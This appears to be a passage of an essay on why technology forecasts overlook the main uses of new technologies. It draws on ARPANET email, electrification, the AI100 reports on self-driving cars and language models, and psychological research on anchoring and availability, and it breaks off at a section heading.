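# Why technology forecasts miss the uses that matter, and how to find what they overlook

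## What a technology forecast predicts and how the present enters it

Technology forecasters predict which machines and techniques people will have, when they will have them and how well they will work. Forecasting became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, and private companies took it up in earnest in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*. Forecasters have repeatedly expected a technology that did arrive, only for people to use it mostly for something the forecasters had left out or thought minor.

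The ARPANET, the computer network that preceded the internet, is a well-documented case. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began the programme in fiscal year 1969 so that researchers at one computer centre could use the programs, data and machines of another. Each centre was then rewriting software that others already had, and DARPA estimated that this duplication more than doubled the national cost of creating and maintaining software. *A History of the ARPANET* (1981), by Bolt Beranek and Newman, the firm that designed the network's switching computers, reports that the first four nodes and the later expansion to nineteen were very close to schedule, and that costs were near the plan for the first two years. The firm's "largest single surprise" was the popularity of network mail. The remote use of one program by another, which the planners had set as a longer-term goal,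 grew more slowly than other uses.

The planners had thought of mail. Programmers at MIT wrote a mail command for the users of a single computer in 1965, and Feinler and Vittal (2022), in *Email Innovation Timeline*, list message service among the five reasons that the 1967 plan gave for building a network. They take the list from a retrospective that the plan's author, Larry Roberts, published in 1986. But Shoch (2023), in *Internet-history Digest, Vol 45, Issue 38*, checked the 1967 paper and found that Roberts had called message service "not an important motivation for a network of scientific computers". Roberts named the right use but gave it little weight, so a reviewer who checked only whether the plan mentioned mail would have approved it.

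The growth of email on the ARPANET was a surprise whatever its exact size and timing, which are less certain than popular accounts suggest. Many accounts say that email made up three quarters of all traffic by 1973 or 1974. Haigh (2020), in *Was email really already 75% of ARPANET traffic by 1973?*, asked fellow historians of computing for the study behind this figure, but they could offer only later recollections. Three veterans of the network thought that email did make up most of the bytes by the end of 1973, though they remembered no study either.

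### Capability, timing, application and social effect

A forecast can be about four things. A *capability* is something a technology can do, such as move data between computers of different makes, described without naming a job that people use it for. *Timing* is the date by which the capability exists or reaches a given level. An *application*, or use, is a particular job people do with the technology, such as sending a colleague a message. *Social effect* is what changes in work, institutions or daily life because people use the technology.

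| Object of the forecast | What the ARPANET's planners expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Different computers share programs and data over leased telephone lines | Achieved, though common protocols were harder to agree on than the planners had hoped |
| Timing | Four nodes, then nineteen, on a set schedule | Very close to schedule |
| Application | Sharing of programs, data and specialised machines, with mail unimportant | Sharing took place, some of it slowly; mail was the great success |
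| Social effect | More research for the same money, less duplicated software | Higher productivity; easier collaboration at a distance, possibly the largest effect of all |

Most of the right-hand column comes from Bolt Beranek and Newman, a contractor with good reason to call the network a success. The firm's remark about mail is easier to trust, because in it the firm admits that the people in charge had not foreseen the network's main use.

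Other forecasts have identified the right application but misjudged the capability. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered gas turbines for aircraft and concluded that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, compared with slightly over one pound for existing engines. Within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower. The economist Rosenberg describes this case in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, along with Concorde, which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers the equivalent of several billion dollars. Anyone who had predicted supersonic passenger flight would have been right about the capability, but wrong if they also expected it to make a profit.

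A technology's social effects are further removed from the machine itself. *Failed technology futures*, a historical survey of how people expected information and communication technology to affect traffic and transport, lists seven features that such expectations tend to neglect. Rosenberg believes that "social change or economic impact is not something that can be extrapolated" from hardware, because the effect depends on what people later design and build with it.

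Forecasters have paid far more attention to some of these four objects than to others. Rosenberg complains that much of the literature focuses on whether a technology will work, and that this has drawn attention away from the other uncertainties. The definition of technology forecasting that the National Academies adopt is similarly limited. It covers invention, timing, performance and rate of diffusion, but refers to a machine or process "serving some useful purpose", as though the purpose were already settled.

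Anyone judging an old forecast therefore has to separate its claims before scoring them. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) recorded whether a predicted event had happened separately from when it happened. In her example, a prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because engineers had built some by then, but a prediction that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. The first is about capability and the second is about people adopting an application, though people casually describe both as "they predicted flying cars". For dates, she allowed a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast's horizon, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Rules like these work reasonably well for judging capability and timing, but they cannot identify uses that nobody wrote down.

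### Two things called extrapolation

Critics who say a forecaster merely extrapolated from the present may mean either of two practices, only one of which deserves the criticism.

Trend extrapolation continues a measured quantity, such as cost or speed, along its past curve. Moore's law, which projects the future improvement of computer processing from its historical rate, is the usual example. The National Academies warn that the forces behind a trend may change, and that a technology's growth tends to follow an S-shaped curve that flattens as the technology matures. Even so, when Mullins analysed 423 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, those based on trend analysis were more accurate than those based on expert opinion. Her sample was limited, because the client chose the source documents partly for their analytical rigour and her team could verify only 57 per cent of the forecasts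 that were specific enough to assess. Her results are enough to justify keeping measured trends in a forecast, but they do not show that any particular curve will hold.

In the other practice, the forecaster takes today's list of problems and products, adds the new technology, and carries the list forward unchanged, without measuring anything. This is easy to do without noticing, because the list tends to be built into the question. For example, someone who asks how soon a machine will be able to do a certain job has already assumed that the job is the one to ask about.

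Trott, Ortt and Van Der Duin's *Failed technology management* calls one consequence "future technology myopia". Developing a technology takes years, and by the time it is finished, the problem it was meant to solve may have gone. In that case, a job drops off the list. With the ARPANET, a job near the bottom of the list rose to the top. Both errors come from assuming that the list will stay the same.

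A little arithmetic shows that the two practices do not even fit together. Suppose that one unit of some capability costs $1,000 today and that the cost halves every two years. After *t* years the cost is

cost = $1,000 × 2^(−*t*/2)

The cost halves five times in ten years, so it falls by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, to about $31. Suppose four jobs each need one unit of the capability. A job worth *v* dollars breaks even, and so becomes worth doing, after 2 × log₂(1,000/*v*) years.

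| Value of the job | Breaks even |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | already worth doing |
| $300 | after about 3.5 years |
| $40 | after about 9.3 years |
| $10 | after about 13.3 years |

Today's list holds only the first job, because nobody would pay $1,000 for $300 of benefit. A forecaster who extends the cost curve to year ten but keeps today's list is being inconsistent, because on that curve two more jobs become worth paying for before the decade ends. The list would still be incomplete if the cost fell more slowly. Over a decade, the cost falls by a factor of about ten if it halves every three years, and by a factor of between five and six if it halves every four.

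This calculation shows which jobs pass a test of cost, but it doesn't show which ones people will want or help a forecaster name the $40 jobs, which is the hard part. Sometimes the obstacle is something other than cost, since a law may forbid the job or customers may not trust the machine with it. But where cost matters, a forecaster who believes the trend should expect new uses. The National Academies cite the satellite navigation system GPS as a case of falling prices and improving performance opening up new applications. GPS began with the military and ended up in everyday consumer electronics.

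### Why general-purpose technologies are harder

Price can hold back a use of a technology, and so can the lack of a *complementary technology*, a second invention without which that use is impossible or uneconomic. Rosenberg describes an invention A whose impact depends on an invention B, which may not exist yet. Network mail depended on computer terminals in this way, and Bolt Beranek and Newman expected it to spread only as fast as ordinary people got access to them.

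After the dynamo came into use in the early 1880s, cheaper current gave rise almost at once to an electrochemical industry that produced aluminium. The electric motor, which became far more widely used, took much longer to develop. Factory owners then had to redesign whole plants around the new source of power, and many would not scrap buildings that still worked. A quarter of US factories used electric power in 1910 and three quarters in 1930, and the gains in measured productivity did not appear until the 1920s. A forecaster in 1885 who knew everything about dynamos would have foreseen the aluminium industry but had little basis for predicting the spread of the motor or the changes in factories that followed.

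Electricity is also a standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, a technology that keeps improving, spreads to many industries and prompts further inventions in them. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, which named the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as likely examples. By prompting further inventions, they mean that progress in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who compare electricity with information technology, describe improvement in terms of steadily falling costs.

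The use of a single-purpose device is rarely in question. The designers of an aircraft engine know that it will drive aircraft, so a forecaster can ask how well it will perform, what it will cost and who will buy it. Each property of a general-purpose technology makes its uses harder to predict. It spreads into dozens of industries that no single forecaster knows from the inside. It improves, so jobs that were once too expensive keep becoming worth doing. It also prompts further inventions, so some of its uses depend on work that people in those industries have not yet begun.

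With the last of these, a forecaster can be right to doubt each use and still be badly wrong about the group. Suppose there are forty possible uses, each needing three inventions that do not yet exist, and each invention has an independent, even chance of arriving within the period. Any one use then has a one-in-eight chance, so a careful forecaster would leave all forty off a list of what to expect, but on average five of them will arrive.

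Forecasters can only partly tell in advance which technologies belong to this class. They can measure a technology's improvement early on, but its spread to other industries and the further inventions it leads to are visible mainly afterwards. Calling a new technology general-purpose is therefore itself a forecast, and forecasters should treat it with the same doubt as any other.

### What "transformative" means

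Economists who study transformative technologies use that word, or similar ones, in a more definite sense than the everyday one, which is often little more than "impressive". IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who write that general-purpose technologies can "radically change the economic environment", but that realising their potential requires people to rethink how they organise production. Rosenberg similarly distinguishes advances that are merely very novel from those that set off widespread further innovation and investment.

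In this sense, a technology is transformative when people across many industries reorganise their work or lives around it. Concorde was an engineering marvel but did not have this effect. The electric motor did, although factory owners took decades to rebuild around it. Because the word describes a social effect, a forecaster can correctly predict that a technology will be transformative but be wrong about nearly every use that makes it so. This is common, and it is a problem for anyone who has to decide which skills to teach or which rules to write.

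Someone making or judging a forecast can work in four steps. The first is to identify which present-day jobs and products supplied the forecast's questions, as self-driving cars did for much of the talk about AI in the 2010s. The second is to assess how much the forecast missed, because most of its predictions can come true even if it omits the technology's main use. The third is to look for omitted uses, either by reasoning from the capability to the jobs it could do or by studying people who already use the technology in ways its makers did not plan. By the autumn of 1973, ARPANET researchers were using the network for mail, which its makers had not planned, and after watching them for a few years, Bolt Beranek and Newman correctly predicted that network mail would spread across the country. The last step is to make plans that do not depend on having found every use, because both methods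 will miss some.

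## How self-driving cars came to stand for AI, and what had happened by 2026

In September 2016, a panel of seventeen specialists published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a forecast of how AI would change everyday life. It was the first report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project that convenes a new panel about every five years. Later panels published reports in September 2021 and November 2026, and the second panel reviewed the 2016 report almost page by page, which makes its forecast unusually easy to check.

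### What the first panel expected

The committee that directs AI100 asked the panel about a typical North American city over the following fifteen years. Barbara Grosz, who chaired the committee, and Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, explain the choice in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The committee had considered studying one technology, such as natural language processing, but preferred to show many technologies at work in one setting. The panel then brainstormed online and chose the sectors where AI seemed most likely to matter: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment and the workplace, and entertainment.

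The panel discussed transportation first and wrote confidently that "autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace". They expected cars to drive better than people, city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work, and traffic jams and parking problems to become obsolete. They cited an outside forecast of wide adoption by 2020. They also foresaw that self-driving cars would influence what people thought of AI as a whole, because these cars would be most people's first encounter with an AI system that had a body.

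The panel had some reason to expect self-driving cars to keep improving. In 2004, every team failed to complete DARPA's driverless challenge in the desert, and engineers had long thought city streets too complex to automate. By 2016, Google's cars had covered 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had sent its customers a partial self-driving feature as a software update. As the panel pointed out, few people had predicted such rapid progress.

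The panel's judgement about generality mattered more for the forecast. It found no "general purpose" AI anywhere, and wrote that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction". This was right about 2016, but it also largely determined what the panel could predict. If every use takes a team years of work, most uses of the next decade will come from projects already under way, and a survey of current projects is a good way to find them. But such a survey will miss many uses if one system can do thousands of jobs with little further engineering, because ordinary users will find many of those jobs themselves. In 2018, Grosz and Stone still wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction".

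The panel discussed mathematics mainly as a research area that had gone out of fashion. It observed that researchers were giving less attention to theorem proving, partly because they had trouble connecting it with the real world. The panel did not predict that machines would fail at mathematics, and it expected some of the older approaches to return, but none of its eight domains was science, mathematics or software development.

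### Driving jobs and crash dilemmas

The US government was asking similar questions. Grosz and Stone report that the AI100 study helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office and the reports that followed. Agreement between the study and those reports is therefore not independent confirmation.

The first White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, came out in October 2016. It used automated vehicles and drones as its worked example of how to regulate AI, and put general AI at least decades away. The second, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, followed in December. Its best-known figure is an estimate by the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economists, that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially alter between 2.2 and 3.1 million existing jobs. The council multiplied the number of jobs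 in each driving occupation by the share it thought exposed.

| Driving job | US jobs (millions) | Share exposed | Jobs exposed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucks | 1.68 | 80–100% | 1.34–1.68 |
| Light trucks and delivery | 0.83 | 20–60% | 0.17–0.50 |
| School buses | 0.51 | 30–40% | 0.15–0.20 |
| Self-employed drivers | 0.36 | 90–100% | 0.33–0.36 |
| Taxis and chauffeurs | 0.18 | 60–100% | 0.11–0.18 |
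| Other buses | 0.17 | 60–100% | 0.10–0.17 |
| Total | about 3.7 | | 2.2–3.1 |

Heavy trucks account for more than half of the total at either end of the range, so the headline number depends mostly on the assumption that self-driving trucks would put at least four in five heavy-truck drivers' jobs at risk. Gittleman and Monaco (2020), in *Truck-Driving Jobs*, later argued that such estimates were far too high. Drivers also secure loads, inspect vehicles and deal with customers, and the early technology suits only long motorway hauls, so they estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 jobs were at risk. The White House economists had themselves warned that they were counting gross losses, without any new jobs, and that they expected the changes to take years or decades. People who repeated the number tended to leave those warnings out.

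Driving also shaped the discussion of ethics. The 2016 panel had asked whom a car should put at risk when it cannot avoid injuring somebody, and researchers at MIT built a website, the Moral Machine, to put that question to the public. Each visitor saw thirteen scenes in which a self-driving car with failed brakes had to harm one of two groups, and chose which to spare. The scenes differed in nine ways, including the number of people, their age and sex, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because the program combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

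*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza, Kim and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Respondents' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences differed between groups of countries. The respondents were volunteers who visited the study's website, and they were disproportionately young, educated men, so the results describe the site's visitors better than they describe national populations.

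The study measured moral preferences on a scale that few researchers had managed, but it was less useful as a guide to what would go wrong with AI, or even with cars. In March 2018, seven months before the paper appeared, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road at night. US accident investigators found that the software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian or predict her path, so the crash involved no choice between victims.

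### What the second panel changed in 2021

AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) reported that the predicted rapid progress in fully autonomous driving had "failed to materialize". The new panel, which shared only one member with the first, blamed the need for exceptional safety in complex physical surroundings, which made the problem harder and more expensive than people had thought. Driverless vehicles were operating in a few places, such as Phoenix, where the weather and roads were favourable.

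In an appendix, the second panel commented on the first panel's report sentence by sentence, calling its forecast of wide adoption by 2020 "overly optimistic, in retrospect". The first panel had thought self-driving cars might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public, but the second compared the likely pace to the gradual switch to flat-screen televisions. It also quoted a much more cautious prediction by Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and one of the seventeen panel members who had signed the 2016 forecast. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 largest cities no earlier than 2028.

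The second panel had also seen the beginnings of what came next. They described GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and similar systems that could write news stories, poems and computer code, and they printed pictures that another OpenAI program had made from a written description. They wrote that summarising text and interactive chat had "great potential". But they thought that these models' lack of deep understanding fundamentally limited them in sensitive work, and that part of the art of using them was finding situations where "incomplete mastery still provides value".

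OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months later, and its users found many such situations without waiting for engineers to build a product for each.

The 2021 panel was close to the 2016 panel on two other points. It listed mathematical discovery among the challenges that remained open, because programs could check proofs but could not yet produce an interesting new conjecture and prove it in a way that people understand. It also believed that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end". Deep learning is the training of large neural networks, the method that underlies these language models. The 2021 panel had corrected the date for the most prominent item on the old list, but had changed its view of how general the technology might become much less.

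### What had happened by November 2026

The third report is titled *AI Goes Mainstream*. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, who chaired its panel of twelve, said that since 2021 powerful general-purpose AI tools had gone "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). By the time of this report, millions of people were using a product of the sort that the first panel could not find and that its chair had called science fiction in 2018.

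Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's twelve main findings. One lists software development, mathematics and creative work, but not driving, as fields that AI is already changing even though people had thought them "beyond its reach".

Many people held that belief, but the earlier AI100 panels did not quite share it. The 2016 panel mentioned programs that composed music and turned written descriptions into 3D scenes, and the 2021 panel mentioned programs that wrote code. They treated these uses much as the ARPANET's planners had treated mail, which the planners named but thought unimportant. The panels missed mathematics more clearly, since the 2016 panel noted only the waning interest in theorem proving and the 2021 panel listed discovery as unsolved.

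Some of the new uses are criminal. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports from the same study that recordings and photographs no longer prove much, and that fraudsters clone voices to extort money. The FBI counted almost $21 billion in American losses to internet crime in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before, and the panel attributes much of the increase to AI. The panel also describes military AI as a transformative force in active conflicts. The first panel had excluded military uses when it chose to write about city life, so their absence is not an omission, a term that covers only uses within a forecast's scope. But a reader in 2016 who took the eight domains for a complete picture would still have missed them.

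It is less clear whether AI is yet transformative in the economists' sense. The panel finds that AI's effects do not show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and writes that AI "is not yet paying its way". Electric motors also spread for years before productivity rose.

The main technical reason for the change was scaling, which means building AI systems with ever more data and computing power. The third panel expects both to run short, and progress to come increasingly from better algorithms and from giving models more time to reason. It may be right, but the earlier panels' forecasts are a reason for caution. The 2016 panel expected researchers to come up against the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone, and the 2021 panel thought deep learning's dominance might be ending. All three panels expected the leading method of their day to reach its limits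 soon, and the first two did so just before that method produced its largest gains. When Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced a talk that Wooldridge gave a week after publication, the organisers asked why the field's own insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go.

### Robotaxis and driverless trucks

Self-driving cars arrived later and in fewer places than the 2016 panel's wording suggests. In the spring of 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was providing about 450,000 passenger trips a week in five US cities. Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had provided 11 million driverless rides during 2025. Both figures come from Stanford's annual AI Index, as reported in Virtual Uncle's *Stanford’s 2026 AI Report Card Is Out and Nobody Looks Great* (2026). Yearly totals lag behind services that are still adding cities, so they are better read as minimums.

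Waymo's figure equals about 64,000 trips a day. A visitor to San Francisco or Phoenix could reasonably call driverless cars commonplace. But in a typical North American city, which the panel was asked about, most residents had still never ridden in one, and private car ownership and parking had changed little. Five cities are also far fewer than the fifty Brooks had in mind.

Several companies had given up. According to Potomac Institute's *Autonomous Vehicles*, the ride-hailing firms Uber and Lyft both got rid of their self-driving units around the end of 2020, apparently disillusioned by delays and development costs. Uber invested $400 million in Aurora, another self-driving developer, which turned mainly to freight.

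Driverless trucks came later than driverless taxis. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without drivers in the spring of 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though Aurora maintained that the observer did not drive. Kodiak had by then started running driverless trucks for a customer on private roads in the West Texas oilfields. In 2025 these operations amounted to a few dozen trucks at most, whereas White House economists had counted 1.68 million heavy-truck jobs, the largest line in their table. Trucks could drive themselves on chosen routes, but job losses were nowhere near the size of the estimate.

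It would be unfair to judge the first panel's forecast yet, because they were writing about 2030, which is four years away, and "soon" has no date. They also hedged more than the famous sentence suggests. They wrote that sudden adoption depended on hardware becoming safe and robust enough, and they warned readers not to underestimate how hard it would be to build reliable machines. They did not know how much better than a human driver a car would need to be before the public accepted it.

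Driving was a sensible subject too. Car crashes are among the largest causes of accidental death in the United States, and the average American commuter drove 25 minutes each way. Some of the panel's less quoted predictions have held up so far, including that home robots would stay confined to a few narrow jobs and that people would not be commuting by flying quadcopter. The panel also noted that language researchers were moving towards systems that "interact with people through dialog", the capability behind the chatbots of the 2020s, six years before most people had used one. But it did not say what jobs people would give such a system.

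They themselves wrote that new jobs are "harder to imagine in advance" than the existing jobs that AI will probably destroy. New uses are also harder to imagine than existing ones.

### What the narrow picture may have cost

A forecast can do harm if people act on it, as might happen in truck driving. A 25-year-old thinking of training as a driver hopes to earn a living from it for decades. If they expect robots to take the work, they may choose another trade, and firms would then run short of drivers long before any robots arrive.

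Cavounidis, Chai, Lang and colleagues (2023) worked out the economics in *Obsolescence Rents*. In their model, workers enter a threatened occupation only if it pays them extra for the risk that it will disappear. A simplified version shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a job has a probability *h* of vanishing in any year, and that losing it costs the worker an amount *L* in retraining and lower pay. The job then has to pay about

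extra pay per year = *h* × *L*

more than a safe alternative. With a 5 per cent yearly risk and a loss of $100,000, that comes to $5,000 a year. Fewer young people enter, the workforce ages, and wages rise, all while the old technology is still doing the work.

The researchers found support for this in data on teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, from the years when motor trucks were on their way. As the trucks' arrival drew nearer, the number of teamsters fell and their average age and wages rose, as the model predicts. This is decent evidence that workers can react to a technology before it displaces them, but it is only an analogy for the truck drivers of the 2010s. Motor trucks were already visible on the streets and improving quickly, whereas self-driving trucks were mostly a story in the news.

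Trucking companies complained of a driver shortage throughout the decade, but they had done so long before anyone expected self-driving trucks, and the job's long hours and weeks away from home explain much of it. Burks and Monaco (2019), in *Is the U.S. Labor Market for Truck Drivers Broken?*, found that the market responded to pay much as other labour markets do. Forecasts of automation could plausibly have kept people out of the job, but nobody has established how large the effect was. To show that it happened, a researcher would need to compare similar would-be drivers who had and had not taken the forecasts seriously.

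If this harm happened, it came from forecasters giving the wrong date for a use they had named. The harm from uses they overlooked is harder to see, because it consists of preparations that people never made. The first sign of AI in employment figures appeared in jobs such as programming and customer service, not in driving. The third AI100 panel cites work by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on people aged 22 to 25 in such jobs, where AI already does part of the work. In June 2026 their employment was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed jobs. Infobae also reports contrary evidence: a study by Anthropic, an AI company, found slower hiring of young people in these occupations but no higher unemployment, and researchers found no effect on earnings or hours in Denmark. If the gloomiest reading is right, a teenager who avoided trucking in 2016 for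 fear of AI and learned to program instead would have moved towards the risk.

Legislators also pictured AI as self-driving cars. The second AI100 panel reported that by 2020, 24 countries had passed laws allowing autonomous vehicles to operate in limited settings, while few had moved to regulate AI as such. Driverless cars could not legally operate without those laws, and legislators would not necessarily have spent the time on chatbots otherwise. But governments that learned to think about AI through cars had practised on a registered product with a known manufacturer and a single purpose.

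The shift in subject is clearest in research on ethics. An experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 let people delegate a task to an AI system. When they could do so by giving it a general goal, such as earning more money, the share who behaved honestly fell from 95 per cent to as low as 12 per cent. Two of the researchers, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, had worked on the Moral Machine. Both studies are about what happens to moral responsibility when a machine acts for a person, but the later one involves a situation that an office worker might meet on any weekday.

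### Driving as a measure of AI as a whole

The prominence of driving led to a second, opposite mistake. Because self-driving cars had come to stand for AI, people mistook their delays for delays in AI as a whole. Someone who had heard in 2016 that robot taxis were imminent, and still could not hail one in 2021, had a natural reason to discount what researchers said next about language models.

Grosz and Stone had warned against hype by pointing out that AI able to help drive a car may not be able to fold laundry, because the two activities make very different demands. But the same reasoning also counts against this inference, since failure at one task is little evidence that AI will fail at another.

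Driving differs from most uses of a chatbot in how often it can afford to go wrong. American drivers cause about one death for every 80 million miles, and a robot has to match something like that with nobody checking its work. A person who asks for a draft letter reads it before sending it, and if one draft in ten is useless they have lost a minute. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI technique fails one time in ten today and that its failure rate falls tenfold every three years. A use that tolerates a failure rate of *p* then becomes practical after

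years = 3 × log₁₀(0.1/*p*)

| Use | Tolerable failure rate | Becomes practical |
|---|---|---|
| Draft that a person reads first | 1 in 10 | now |
| Routine customer request, unsupervised | 1 in 1,000 | after 6 years |
| Decision that could kill someone, unsupervised | 1 in 10 million | after 18 years |

The technology improves at the same speed in every row. Someone watching only the bottom row sees nothing usable for eighteen years and may conclude that the field has stalled. Mathematics belongs nearer the top, because a computer can check a formal proof and a failed attempt wastes only time.

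In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be open to the public in ten US cities by July 2023, and lost. He had put the probability at 60 per cent, and he went on to make about a dozen similar bets because nearly everyone he met disagreed with him. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023), he thought 30 to 40 per cent would have been a better estimate, because expert doubts had reflected real obstacles that the experts found hard to put into words. But he also thought 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60.

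He made the bets because he reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident that today's limitations will last. He lost money on driving. But over the same seven years, language models went from producing barely coherent paragraphs to passing professional exams, so a sceptic who won those bets would have been wrong to treat the result as evidence about AI in general.

Some well-informed people still compare AI to self-driving cars, and the best of them do so with care. Andrej Karpathy, who led the self-driving software team at Tesla for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that driving shows how far a demonstration is from a product. He had taken a faultless ride in one of Google's cars about a decade earlier. In his experience, each further "nine" of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the last.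 He expected AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, to become reliable through the same slow process. He also thought writing important software resembled driving, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, also urged much more caution when the stakes are high, as in radiology or driverless cars, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). That advice has held up well, but the wider claim in his title has not, since the main advances of the following years came from scaling up deep learning.

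A forecaster can usually tell in advance which uses of AI the comparison with self-driving cars fits. Driving is a fair guide to jobs in which errors have serious consequences and nobody catches them in time, but little guide to jobs in which a person or another program can easily discard a bad result. Many of the uses that spread first after 2022 were of the second kind. Karpathy's warning about software applies much more to code that goes straight into a bank's payment system than to code that a programmer tests first.

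The people who measure AI have also stopped giving driving a special place. VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* reports that the 2021 AI Index left out its data on progress in self-driving cars. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers the subject again, in a few pages at the end of a long chapter on technical performance, after software, mathematics, finance, law and AI agents.

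## Why familiar uses come to mind first

The 2016 AI100 forecast gave transportation a domain of its own and gave none to mathematics or software. The seventeen specialists who wrote it knew the technology about as well as anyone, so ignorance of it does not explain these choices. Psychologists have found several ways in which capable people stay close to what they have recently seen or used. Their experiments used tasks ranging from guessing a percentage to drawing an alien, and some of these tasks are much more like listing a technology's uses than others.

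### Anchoring and the numbers in a forecast

*Anchoring* means starting a judgement from whatever is at hand and moving too little away from it. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked the volunteers to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel gave 10 and 45 when it gave 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, and later experimenters have reproduced it for numbers many times.

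People can also supply the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

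The same error can affect dates and probabilities in a technology forecast. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that should have contained an unknown quantity 98 per cent of the time. In most of the studies, the true value fell outside the range about 30 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to people starting from their best guess and adjusting too little in either direction. A forecaster who picks a likely year and then adds a margin is doing much the same.

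Anchoring also distorts the way people combine probabilities. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was one-tenth red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the first bet, although the second was slightly better:

chance of at least one red = 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

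Their explanation is that people start from the 10 per cent chance on a single draw and adjust too little. Forecasting unexpected uses of a technology poses the same problem, because any one of many possible uses may arrive. If forty possible uses each have an independent one-in-eight chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (7/8)⁴⁰, or more than 99 per cent. A forecaster who starts from one in eight will probably estimate a much lower chance.

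The word "anchored" is accurate for a date or a probability, but only a loose comparison for a list of uses. To show anchoring in the sense of these experiments, a researcher has to place the starting point and the answer on the same scale and measure how far people moved. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes adjustment from an anchor as "usually employed in numerical prediction when a relevant value is available". No such scale runs from self-driving cars to proving theorems, so nobody can measure how far a forecaster who wrote "delivery drones" had moved. Calling a list "anchored" therefore describes it as close to the present without explaining why it is.

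### Availability and the weight given to each use

*Availability* means judging something likely or important because examples come easily to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read out lists of well-known men and women and asked whether each list contained more men or more women. The men were more famous in some lists and the women in others. For every list, people wrongly thought the sex with the more famous names was more numerous. Self-driving cars were similarly famous among the uses of AI in 2016, so they probably came to mind more easily than other uses.

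Another of their examples concerns how people search their memory. Most people think that more English words begin with a given consonant than have it as their third letter, because it is much easier to search for words by their first letter. They think so even of *r* and *k*, which are more common in third place. Forecasters who look for uses industry by industry may have a similar problem. Searching under "transport" brings up transport jobs, but sending mail belonged to no particular industry, so a search of this kind could miss it.

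Availability also affects judgements about things people have to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman asked subjects to estimate how many different committees of a given size could be formed from ten people. The median answer was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The true number is 45 in both cases, since choosing eight members is the same as choosing two to leave out. Small committees are easier to picture, so people think there are more of them. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that planners make a similar mistake when they underestimate the risk of an expedition because some of its dangers "simply do not come to mind". Overlooked uses are much like overlooked dangers, but they did not test the suggestion about expeditions in an experiment.

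Common things tend to come to mind faster than rare ones, so ease of recall is usually a good guide to how common something is. It explains the ARPANET case rather poorly, because Larry Roberts did think of mail when he wrote the 1967 plan but judged it unimportant for a network of scientific computers.

### Functional fixedness

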